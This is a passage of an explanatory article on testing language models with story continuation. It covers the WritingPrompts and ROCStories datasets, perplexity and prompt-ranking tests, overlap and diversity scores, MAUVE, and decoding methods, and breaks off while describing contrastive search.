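# Story continuation from writing prompts as a test of language models

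## The task, the dataset and what is measured

Story continuation is a writing task for language models, the programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. A researcher gives the model a short premise, called a writing prompt, and the model writes a story from it. In one prompt from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, you are, roughly, an exterminator who has died and entered an arena. You must fight every creature you ever killed, including the insects, to decide whether you go to heaven or hell. Since 2018 researchers have used such prompts to judge whether models write natural sentences, maintain a coherent plot, keep characters consistent and follow the premise.

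*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) prints three stories written from the exterminator prompt. In a forum user's story, the narrator has been fighting bare-handed for 3,000 years, against raccoons in the morning and skunks in the evening. One model's story opens with a ramble about who deserves to be an exterminator. Another model's story starts in hell, and a few sentences later hell has become a young man lying unconscious on his floor. A reader comparing the three has little trouble telling them apart, but quantifying the difference is much harder.

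### Three forms of the task

In the simplest form of the task, the model sees only the prompt. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, had their models write 150 words from each prompt. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for 500 words.

Some tests give the model the opening of a story, with or without a prompt. In one test in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), the model continues a story from a prompt and an opening. The judge also sees how a human writer continued the same opening, and uses that text as a fixed standard of quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses no prompt. It cuts off public-domain books in the middle of a scene, and the model has to continue from that point in the same voice, at about the length of the author's own continuation. An opening makes the test stricter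 because the model has to stay consistent with names, facts and a tone that somebody else chose. With only a prompt, the model invents its own characters and can contradict only itself and the premise.

In the remaining form, the system is given a story that is complete except for its ending. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) introduced this form in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write about 50,000 realistic five-sentence stories about everyday life. This collection, ROCStories, has since grown to 98,161 stories. For the accompanying Story Cloze Test, workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote one right and one wrong ending, and the system has to choose between them. In one story, Jim runs up a $10,000 credit card debt and realizes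 that he has been foolish. In one ending he makes a plan to repay the debt, and in the other he opens another credit card.

The best system of 2016 chose the right ending 58.5% of the time, compared with 51.3% for always picking the first ending. People scored 100%, partly because the researchers kept only the 3,742 of 13,500 cases in which three checkers had all accepted the right ending and rejected the wrong one.

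Choosing an ending tests reading more than writing. Researchers can apply the test to a story-writing model by checking to which of the two endings the model assigns the higher probability, as Mostafazadeh and colleagues suggested. Others have turned the test into a short writing task. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), several models each continued 200 of the four-sentence openings for 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the language model Claude picked the better of two continuations.

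### How WritingPrompts was built

On r/WritingPrompts, some users post premises and others reply with stories. Fan and colleagues downloaded three years of these prompts and stories. They removed deleted posts, posts by bots, announcements, moderators' comments and any story under 30 words. The remaining 303,358 pairs of prompt and story make up the WritingPrompts dataset. The average prompt has 28.4 words and the average story has 734.5, though prompts vary a good deal. One reads, in full, "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest".

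The researchers used 90% of the prompts for training models, 5% for tuning them and 5% for testing them. They divided the data by prompt, so a test prompt should not also appear in the training data with a different story. Many prompts have more than one story. Huang and colleagues count 97,223 prompts and 272,600 stories in the training data, an average of 2.8 stories per prompt with a standard deviation of 4.14. The standard deviation is larger than the average, which suggests that a small number of popular prompts have a great many stories each.

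Early experiments rarely used the stories at full length. Fan and colleagues trained on at most the first 1,000 words and generated only 150, to make the work easier for human judges. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), See, Pappu and colleagues used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which could handle only 1,024 tokens at once, so they dropped every longer prompt-story pair. They also cut the human stories to 150 words for comparison. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer also stopped at 150 words, about a fifth of an average story, trimming back to the last full sentence. Much of the early evidence is therefore about how models begin stories, and could not show whether a model would lose track of the plot by word 600.

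A story on the forum should take its inspiration from the prompt, but it need not meet every requirement. In a copy of the forum's posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, an automatic reminder under the prompts includes the line "Responses don't have to fulfill every detail". Writers do depart from the prompts. In one prompt there, the narrator loves a happily married woman who is dying of cancer, and the devil will save her if the narrator gives up true love for good and never tells her. In one reply, the woman marries only after she recovers, no devil appears, and the narrator ends up happy with somebody else.

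The forum allows stories that take liberties with their prompts, but this causes a problem when researchers use such a story as the reference, the human text against which they compare a model's attempt. The human writer can lose marks for those liberties, while a model can gain marks by following every clause of the prompt.

### Why researchers took it up

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes directed from open-ended generation. Translation is directed because the source sentence fixes most of what the output may say, while story continuation is open-ended because a prompt rules out very little. Fan and colleagues rejected the usual automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE, because these count the words and phrases that a text shares with a human version, and the model is not meant to reproduce one particular story.

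Stories also have to stay consistent over hundreds of words, which was difficult for the models of 2018. A model can predict the next word fairly well from the last few, but to use a detail from the prompt in the story's fifth paragraph, it has to connect distant parts of the text that are often only loosely related. The dataset provided about 200 million words of human fiction to train models on, without anyone having to commission it.

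Ma, Susilo and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation*, surveyed 57 papers from 2021 to 2025 and found that ROCStories (13 papers) and WritingPrompts (12) were still by far the most common datasets. They object that non-professionals wrote both, so the quality is uneven, and that the stories are too short for testing long fiction. They also expect contamination, because training data drawn from large parts of the web may include the stories used to test a model.

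Until about 2022, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on WritingPrompts before testing it, meaning they trained it further on the forum's stories. Now they mostly give a general model the prompt and an instruction. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the instruction is to continue the story naturally within a word limit.

### Four qualities of a story

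Fluency means that the sentences are grammatical and read naturally. Coherence means that the sentences and events fit together and make sense as a whole. Character consistency means that characters keep the same traits, knowledge, relations and history throughout. Prompt adherence, which many papers call relevance, is how closely the story follows its prompt.

Here is an invented continuation of the exterminator prompt:

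> The gate went up and the wasps came out first. Dana had cleared nests for thirty years without a single sting, so she knew to stand still, and they settled on the sand around her. The rats were worse. She kicked at them and held her left arm out of reach, the one that had never healed properly after the hornets got her in her first summer on the job. When the last rat lay still, Dana rinsed her coffee cup and went back to the meeting.

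The passage is fluent and follows the prompt, with an arena, dead pests, and Dana, who killed them for a living. It fails on character consistency because a woman who went thirty years without a sting cannot have an old injury from hornets. It also fails on coherence, because the last sentence introduces a coffee cup and a meeting unrelated to anything before them. The contradiction about stings is easier to miss because each of the two sentences makes sense on its own, and in a full-length story they might be 500 words apart.

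Researchers define coherence differently. Karpinska and colleagues asked raters how well the sentences fit together, whereas Chhun and colleagues define coherence as how much the story makes sense. A rater using the first, narrower definition might mark Dana's story down only for the meeting, while a rater using the broader one might also mark it down for the hornets. Raters also apply their own standards. The English teachers who rated 400 stories for *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) mostly judged grammar by punctuation, word choice and subject-verb agreement, but one did not consider punctuation part of grammar. To judge relevance, they just checked whether the story was based on the prompt.

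Evaluators were late to score character consistency separately. Karpinska and colleagues looked at 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk workers to judge stories and other open-ended text. Fluency or grammar was a criterion in 19 of the papers, relevance in 10 and coherence in 9. Character consistency is not among the common criteria that Karpinska and colleagues list. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* scores it separately, from 0 to 4, alongside continuity of events, facts, and perspective and voice.

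### How a model picks its words

At every step a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, in view of all the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Generating a story from the probabilities requires a rule for choosing a token at each step, which is called decoding. Choosing the most probable text works badly. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a news item about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence. The model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they instead drew each token at random according to its probability, the text turned to gibberish. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but their combined probability is high enough that one of them soon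 gets picked, and the model then has to continue from the mistake.

The common remedies cut off unlikely tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and sample from the tokens that are left. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) groups these methods under the name truncated sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p.

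Suppose that after "She opened the" a model gives "door" a probability of 0.5, "box" 0.2 and "window" 0.1, and spreads the other 0.2 over thousands of words. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps only "door" and "box" and rescales their probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.75 also keeps "window", because the first two add up to only 0.7.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that no fixed k suits every position in a text. A small k makes the writing bland where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k allows nonsense where only one or two make sense. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number of candidate words as the probabilities change. Fan and colleagues used top-k with k = 10, and Karpinska and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. A rating of a model's story therefore depends on the decoding rule as well as the model, and the same model can look dull or incoherent under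 a different setting.

### Ratings, agreement and rank correlation

Researchers usually score a story by asking people to rate each quality from 1 to 5. More than half of the 45 papers in the Mechanical Turk survey did this, and most of those labelled only the ends of the scale, for instance "lowest" and "highest". Raters then decide for themselves what separates a 3 from a 4. Typically three people rate each story and the researchers average their scores.

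Stories with different individual ratings can have the same average. Three raters gave the human-written exterminator story 5, 2 and 4 for relevance. The model-written story in which hell turns into a young man got 5, 3 and 3. Both stories average 3.67 for relevance and also for coherence.

Researchers therefore also report inter-rater agreement, which is how consistently different people score the same story. The simplest measure is the share of stories to which all raters give the same score, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

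Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores, such as human ratings and a program's scores, agree on the order of the stories. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of stories that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four stories A, B, C, D and a program ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's coefficient is calculated from the rank numbers themselves. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

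Chhun and colleagues compute correlations in two ways. At the story level, they compare the stories that different models wrote for the same prompt, then average over the prompts. At the system level, they average each model's scores over all prompts, then compare the models. The 72 automatic scores they tested mostly did better at the system level, where averaging over 96 prompts smooths out errors on single stories. A program can put ten models in roughly the right order and still be unreliable at judging which of two stories is better.

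## Tests based on the probabilities a model assigns

A researcher can test a story model without having it write anything, by giving it a human-written story and measuring the probability it assigns to each word. A model that has learned how stories are usually written should assign higher probabilities to the words of real ones than a model that has not. These tests are inexpensive and need no human raters, and the first papers on WritingPrompts relied on them heavily.

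### Perplexity

The usual score is perplexity. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the standard definition, which for a single text of N tokens is:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

This amounts to multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens and raising the product to the power −1/N. Lower is better.

Suppose a model reads "She opened the door" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5. The product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 0.001 to the power −1/4, or about 5.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely words at each step. If the writer had chosen "coffin" instead of "door", and the model had given it a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 47. A writer may well choose a word because nobody would expect it, but its low probability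 raises the perplexity just as it would for any other word.

Perplexity also depends on N, and so on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a second model gives the same sentence the same total probability, 0.001, but its tokeniser splits "opened" into "open" and "ed", N rises to 5 and the perplexity falls to about 4.0, although the model predicts the sentence no better. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) corrects for this by dividing by the number of words instead of tokens, which gives both models 5.6.

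Even this is an approximation, because a model also assigns a little probability to ways of splitting the sentence that its tokeniser never uses, and adding them all up would take too long. Single words are harder still, and Pimentel and Meister (2024) found in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that many linguistic studies had calculated their probabilities incorrectly. The tokenisers of the GPT family mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of "open" includes cases where the word turns out to be "opened". These errors largely cancel out over a whole story, but they matter more for claims about how surprising a particular word is.

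### The fusion model and its prompts

Fan and colleagues' first models ignored the prompt. These were sequence-to-sequence models, in which one part reads the prompt and another writes the story. They had mostly learned the easier part of the task, predicting each word from the ones just before it.

Their solution, the fusion model, was to train one sequence-to-sequence model, freeze it, and train a second one with access to the first one's internal states. A learned gate set how much each model contributed to each word. Since the first model could already handle grammar and common phrases, the second could improve the predictions only by learning something the first had not learned, such as the connection to the prompt. In a story for the prompt "Gates of Hell", the frozen model mostly supplied common words and punctuation, and the second mostly supplied rarer words like "horned" and "robe".

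The fusion model reached a perplexity of 36.56 on the test stories. A single model without fusion scored 37.94, and two such models averaged together scored 36.93, so by this measure fusion was hardly better than averaging. The difference was clearer when people read the stories. Judges on Mechanical Turk saw three stories and their three prompts in shuffled order and had to match them. Fan and colleagues used 105 stories from each model, with 15 judges for every group of three. Random guessing would get all three right one time in six. Averaging two models did not improve the judges' accuracy, but fusion raised it by 7%. Most of this improvement probably didn't show up in perplexity because perplexity averages over every word, and only a few words in a story depend on the prompt.

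The matching task measures little more than whether a story is on topic. A program that looked up the most similar prompt in the training data and copied the start of that prompt's human-written story did about as well as the fusion model.

Fan and colleagues also devised an automatic version called prompt ranking. The model computes the probability of a human story given its true prompt and given each of nine randomly chosen prompts. It succeeds if the true prompt makes the story most probable. They ran this on 1,000 test stories, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Because all ten comparisons use the same story, its length and rare words cannot distort the result, as they can with perplexity. But random prompts are easy to rule out. If the story has a dragon in it and only one of the ten prompts mentions dragons, the model can pick the right prompt without understanding the rest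 of the premise.

In the paper's best-known result, readers preferred stories written from a prompt 67% of the time. One system invented a prompt and then wrote a story from it, while the other wrote a story with no prompt. Five judges compared each of 400 pairs. Fan and colleagues credit the two-step method, but the first system also used the fusion model, with 255 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), while the second used a plain language model with about half as many. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the preference came from having a prompt and how much from using a bigger and better model.

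### GPT-2 against the fusion model

A year later, See and colleagues compared the fusion model with the smallest GPT-2, which did better on every test. GPT-2 had 117 million parameters, less than half as many as the fusion model, and no special components for handling prompts, but it had already been trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. See and colleagues fine-tuned it on the forum's stories, joining each prompt and its story into one text with a marker between them.

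| Test on human stories | Fusion model | GPT-2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word (lower is better) | 37.54 | 31.54 | not applicable |
| True prompt ranked first of ten | 39.8% | 80.16% | 10% |
| Errors on swapped sentences | 3.44% | 2.17% | 93.33% |

The perplexities are comparable because See and colleagues divided GPT-2's total log loss by the number of words as the fusion model counts them. The comparison probably still makes the fusion model look slightly better than it should, because that model uses a single "unknown word" marker for all the rarest words, whereas GPT-2 has to spell them out.

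On prompt ranking, Fan and colleagues reported 16.3% for the fusion model, but See and colleagues got 39.8% when they ran the released version. See and colleagues had left out the longest stories, but that barely changed the model's perplexity, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference. They sent their code to Fan and colleagues, who replied that the software might have changed between the original experiments and its release. Neither paper resolves the discrepancy. GPT-2's score is twice the fusion model's by See and colleagues' figure and five times by Fan and colleagues'.

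### Sentence order

For the third test, See and colleagues took the first 15 sentences of each story and made 14 altered versions, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. A model made an error if it gave any of the 14 a higher probability than the original. Both models were least sensitive to swaps near the beginning. They may have had too little context there, or the order of a story's first sentences may matter less.

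Small cues often reveal the order of two neighbouring sentences. For instance, an answer comes after its question, and "he" usually comes after the name. Error rates of 2% and 3% therefore may not show that the models follow the order of events.

In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) removed many of these cues by shuffling whole blocks of sentences and keeping the order within each block. They then measured how often a larger version of GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the original text than to the shuffled text. On stories from Reddit, it did so 89.5% of the time when single sentences were shuffled, but only 53.8% of the time with blocks of five, where guessing would give 50%. On news articles its accuracy fell much less, from 95.3% to 85.3%, while people still scored 94% with blocks of five. Laban and colleagues did not test people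 on the Reddit stories, some of which might read almost as well in a different order. Still, the drop suggests that GPT-2's probabilities depended mostly on whether each sentence fitted the one before it, and much less on whether the whole story made sense.

Training a model for such a test makes the result even harder to interpret. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned another model, RoBERTa, to recognise shuffled news articles, and it reached 97.8% accuracy after ten minutes of training. They think it probably learned what shuffled text looks like, so they recommend giving the test only to models that have never trained on shuffled text.

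### Why a good scorer can be a poor writer

GPT-2 beat the fusion model on all three tests, but its stories were still bad. When it sampled from only its two most probable tokens, it got stuck in loops, repeating that the narrator had always been a strong man. When it sampled from the top 1,000, it avoided the loops but contradicted itself in one story, where a plane sits idle "at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night".

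When a model scores a human story, it predicts each word from the text a person wrote before it. If it gives the right word a low probability, its score gets worse, but the next prediction still follows the right word. When it generates a story, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Scoring also involves no decoding rule, so a model's perplexity is the same whether the rule used for generation makes its stories repetitive or nonsensical. To pass a ranking test, a model only has to give the real story a slightly higher probability than a damaged copy. It can do this while giving far too much probability to thousands of bad continuations that the test never includes.

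A model can score high on prompt ranking and still copy from prompts too literally. GPT-2 was much more sensitive to prompts than the fusion model, but it often copied in this way when k was small. In one prompt, every cry of "long live the queen" extends the queen's life. The human writer told the story from the deathbed of Prince Charles, who has waited for the throne all his life. GPT-2 used the word "queen" three times in one sentence, which opens with the remark that "this queen is the queen of England".

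Ending-choice tests have the same limitation, but researchers still use them. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on the English part of XStoryCloze, a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test, by taking the ending each model gave the higher probability as its choice. Google's Gemma-2-2B was right 82.7% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 85.0%, compared with 58.5% for the best system of 2016. But when the same models wrote text, Liu and colleagues used a special decoding method to reduce repetition and broken text.

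However, one experiment suggests that models use some of the same internal features to recognise stories and to write them. Liu and colleagues found features that became more active the more story-like a text was, then switched them off. Gemma's accuracy at choosing endings fell by about 9 percentage points more than when they switched off the same number of random features. Its writing also became less story-like. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating for how prominently characters act and experience events fell by 1.86, compared with 0.36 for random features. This is only partial evidence, because switching off the story features also damaged the writing in general.

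### QUIET: filling in blanks instead of choosing

*QUIET* (Zou and Xu, 2026) starts from this gap between recognising and writing. Zou and Xu point out that a skilled critic need not be a good novelist, and that a test with one decision cannot show whether a writer keeps a story consistent over many. In their test, the model must fill all 36 blanks in a complete mystery story. For example, the narrator has something wrong with his brain, and the model must invent a condition that causes him pain, a job that depends on it, and an object he has to carry. Later blanks require that the object fit in a coat pocket and that it have a backup. A careless early choice can make the later blanks very hard to fill.

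Zou and Xu divide the blanks into seven groups and score each group as follows:

score = satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, so the story can score at most 14. A group with a satisfaction of 0.8 and a surprise of 0.5 scores 1.2, and a group that meets none of its requirements scores 0 however original it is.

Zou and Xu describe the scoring as information-theoretic, but it uses no probabilities from the models that take the test. Three model judges score satisfaction by rating how well the text meets 20 written requirements. A program scores surprise by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring its distance from the average of all 12 models' answers, so a model scores higher when it differs more from the others. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the 12, had the second-highest surprise score, and Zou and Xu acknowledge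 that this probably reflects its age more than its creativity.

GPT-3.5 came last overall with 6.44, and the other 11 models scored between 7.46 and 8.69. Separating a 2022 model from later ones is a modest result, and there are reasons to distrust the order of the other 11. The three judges agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27, and a coarser rating scale did not change this. Two of the judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, were also among the models tested, so they rated their own answers, and they came second and third for satisfaction. The test also used only one story, which was in Chinese.

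Before designing the scoring, Zou and Xu also gave the story to 135 literary enthusiasts. Of these, 100 gave up partway, 31 handed in complete but predictable answers, and 4 made a shortlist. Zou and Xu take this as support for their theory and conclude that no model matched the four best people. But they never scored the human answers with their method, so the models' scores of 6.44 to 8.69 can't be compared with human scores. They also don't report whether people prefer the stories that score higher. They suggest that the people who stopped could tell when their earlier choices had left no way forward, which the models could not. Some participants said this, but others may have tired of a voluntary exercise with 36 blanks. QUIET makes models write, which ending-choice tests do not, but so far it measures only how well they meet a list of requirements and how much their answers differ from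 those of other models. Neither measure has been tested to see whether it correlates with good writing.

### Perplexity and current models

Changes in how models are trained since 2019 have undermined perplexity as a measure of writing. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, news and chat. The RLHF versions had worse perplexity on all nine, even on the kind of conversations they had been trained for. Fine-tuning both versions on the target text did not close the gap.

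Yet RLHF models are much better at writing long, coherent text. Li and colleagues think the two results are connected. To stay coherent over several paragraphs, a model benefits from making its own next steps predictable, so it concentrates its probability on fewer continuations. When RLHF models continued their own text, the most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Human writers often choose other continuations, to which the model gives a low probability. It would therefore be a mistake to have a post-trained model score its own stories, since it gives them high probabilities whether or not they are good.

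None of the nine collections was fiction, but the effect does not seem limited to certain kinds of text or to older models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predict human behaviour, and the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. Across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the base versions improved and the gap between them and the post-trained versions grew.

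Researchers cannot calculate perplexity for closed models, which run only on the developer's servers. They would need the probability of each word in a text they choose. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model that has provided this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21. Some closed models do return probabilities for the words they generate, along with a few alternatives, but this is also becoming rarer. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Claude has never offered these probabilities and Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 alternatives per token, whereas GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations.

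A researcher could try to get around this by giving the model a human story one word at a time and looking for the writer's next word among the five alternatives. The method would fail whenever the writer chose an unexpected word, and unexpected words affect perplexity most. Asking the model to state the probability in words does not help either, because a model has no direct access to its own probabilities, as Michaelov and colleagues note.

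Perplexity remains usable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It can fairly compare two base models, or one model at different points in its training, if it is calculated per word and on stories that neither model has trained on. That rules out most of WritingPrompts, which has been public since 2018. When a base model is compared with a post-trained one, the difference in perplexity mainly reflects the post-training, and the model with the worse score may well write better stories.

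## Comparing text statistics with human stories

Perplexity and prompt ranking measure how well a model predicts stories that people wrote. Other automatic scores evaluate the stories the model writes itself. They need only the text, so researchers can use them on closed models too. Some compare a story with the human-written reference for its prompt, some compare a collection of model stories with a collection of human ones, and some count how often a story repeats itself.

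### Overlap with one reference story

Researchers developed BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, where two good versions of a text should share many words. The simplest version of ROUGE, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's story + words in the reference)

If a word occurs twice in one text and once in the other, it counts as shared once. BLEU also counts shared sequences of up to four words. It divides the counts by the length of the model's text only, then lowers the score if that text is shorter than the reference.

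Neither score recognises synonyms. BERTScore does, because it compares embeddings of the words in their context. For each token in the reference, a program finds the most similar token in the model's story, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Matching in the other direction gives the precision, and the score combines the two:

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

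BERTScore gives some credit for matching "glass" with "mirror", but it still measures whether two texts have the same content, which makes sense only if they should. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) applies it to stories that retell scientific papers, which ought to stay close to those papers. A story written from a prompt only has to stay close to the prompt.

### A worked example

A score that needs no reference is distinct-n, the share of a story's n-word sequences that are different from one another:

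distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For single words, it is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Many papers instead report rep-n, the percentage of sequences that are repeated. Some multiply distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 together and call the product "diversity".

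Suppose the prompt is "Mirrors now show whatever was in front of them an hour ago", and the reference story begins:

> Tom wiped the mirror and saw a stranger using his razor. The front door was still locked.

One model writes:

> Grandma died at noon. Until one, she was still in the mirror, knitting, and we all sat and watched her.

Another writes:

> The stranger locked Tom and his razor saw a mirror. Still, my front door was using soup.

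| Text | Words | Shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 17 | 17 | 1.00 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| Grandmother story | 20 | 5 | 10/37 = 0.27 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Soup story | 17 | 15 | 30/34 = 0.88 | 17/17 = 1.00 |

The grandmother story makes good use of the premise, but the only words it shares with the reference are "the", "mirror", "and", "was" and "still". The soup story is nonsense made almost entirely of the reference's words, so its ROUGE-1 is more than three times as high. The soup story still ranks higher when pairs of neighbouring words are counted, since four of its 16 pairs occur in the reference, compared with two of the grandmother story's 19. The soup story also has the highest Distinct-1, because it never repeats a word, and the human text has the lowest.

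Models rarely write anything this bad, but the same problem shows up with real stories. In the exterminator example from Chhun and colleagues, the human story and the one in which hell turns into a young man had the same average ratings for relevance and coherence, but their BERTScores were 1.00 and 0.52. The human story was its own reference, so it would have scored 1.00 however badly it was written. The rambling story about who deserves to be an exterminator scored 0.50, almost the same as the hell story, although its average relevance rating was 2 and the hell story's was 3.67.

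These scores therefore can't show whether a model writes as well as a person. Many prompts in WritingPrompts have several human stories, so a researcher could make the comparison fairer by scoring one human story against another. If two people's stories for a prompt overlap no more than a model's story and a person's do, a low score isn't evidence that the model writes worse than a person.

### Repetition comes mostly from decoding

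See and colleagues used distinct-n to find out why early models' stories were so repetitive. They generated 1,000 stories of exactly 150 words at each of several top-k sampling settings. At k = 10, the setting Fan and colleagues had used, the fusion model's distinct-1 was 42.4%, or about 64 different words per story. Human stories of the same length averaged 60.0%, or about 90 different words.

As k increased, distinct-1 rose for both the fusion model and GPT-2, and it approached the human level when the models sampled from almost their whole vocabulary. GPT-2 had trained on 45 times as much text but was nearly as repetitive as the fusion model at the same k. See and colleagues concluded that the decoding rule was the main cause of repetition and that more training data alone was unlikely to solve it.

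The experiment also shows the limits of distinct-1. The models matched human variety only at settings where they also wrote a lot of nonsense. A very low distinct-1 reliably indicates that a story is stuck in a loop, but a normal one does not mean the story is good. Every text in the experiment had 150 words, which matters because longer stories repeat common words more often. A good 700-word story can therefore have a lower distinct-1 than a poor 150-word one.

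### MAUVE: comparing two collections

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score that compares model stories and human stories as groups, so no story has to resemble a particular reference. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and a program groups similar embeddings into clusters. P is the distribution of human stories across the clusters, and Q is the distribution of model stories.

The program then compares both distributions with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

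KL(P‖R) = Σᵢ P(i) · log( P(i) / R(i) )

KL(Q‖R) is large when the model often writes text that people rarely write, such as repetitive loops. KL(P‖R) is large when people write kinds of story that the model does not. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 when the two collections have the same distribution and near 0 when they hardly overlap. Many papers multiply it by 100.

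A model that writes exactly like forum users gets a perfect MAUVE score, and one that writes much better than they do loses points for being different. If the embeddings cover only the stories, pairing every story with the wrong prompt would not change the score.

*MAUVE* compares MAUVE scores with human judgments for web text, but for WritingPrompts it compares them with the accuracy of a program trained to tell model stories from human ones. The rank correlation was 0.893, which shows that MAUVE tracked how easy the model stories were to detect, not necessarily how good they were.

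### WritingPrompts as a test bed for decoding

A poor decoding rule can easily make a story dull or incoherent, so WritingPrompts became a standard test for new rules.

DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on the dataset and varied the threshold p of nucleus sampling. The model always picks the most probable token at p = 0 and samples from all tokens at p = 1. Five raters scored each of 100 stories per setting from 1 to 4. Coherence, fluency and relevance were highest at p = 0.7 and interestingness at p = 0.9, and ratings fell more clearly outside that range. Distinct-n, by contrast, tends to keep rising as sampling becomes more random.

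DeLucia and colleagues found that none of the established automatic scores correlated well with any of the four ratings. Unreliable ratings may be part of the reason, since no automatic score can correlate well with ratings that are mostly noise. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*Locally Typical Sampling* proposed filtering tokens by how surprising they are, measured as the negative logarithm of their probability. The method calculates the average surprise expected from the model's next-token probabilities, then keeps the tokens closest to that average until their probabilities add up to a threshold τ. Unlike top-k and nucleus sampling, it can exclude the most probable token for being too predictable.

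The researchers tested nine settings across five decoding methods on WritingPrompts with a large GPT-2. Five raters judged each of 200 stories per setting. Typical sampling with τ = 0.2 had the lowest MAUVE score of the nine (0.78) but the highest human rating (4.15 out of 5). With τ = 0.95, it had the highest MAUVE score (0.96) and a human rating of 4.13.

This is weaker evidence against MAUVE than it looks, because the raters could hardly distinguish the methods from one another or from people. All nine ratings were between 4.09 and 4.15, with standard errors of 0.02, and the human stories got 4.12. Still, a large drop in MAUVE came with no visible drop in quality. MAUVE was also unstable. In a preliminary search that used embeddings from the standard GPT-2, τ = 0.2 scored best on MAUVE for stories. In the final test, which used embeddings from GPT-2 large, the same setting came last.

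The clearest disagreement between MAUVE and human raters comes from a comparison of two methods with confusingly similar names. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) uses two models, and picks the plausible token whose probability under the large model most exceeds its probability under the small one. Contrastive search needs only one model. As Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, explain, it takes the k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of:

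(1 − α) × probability − α × similarity

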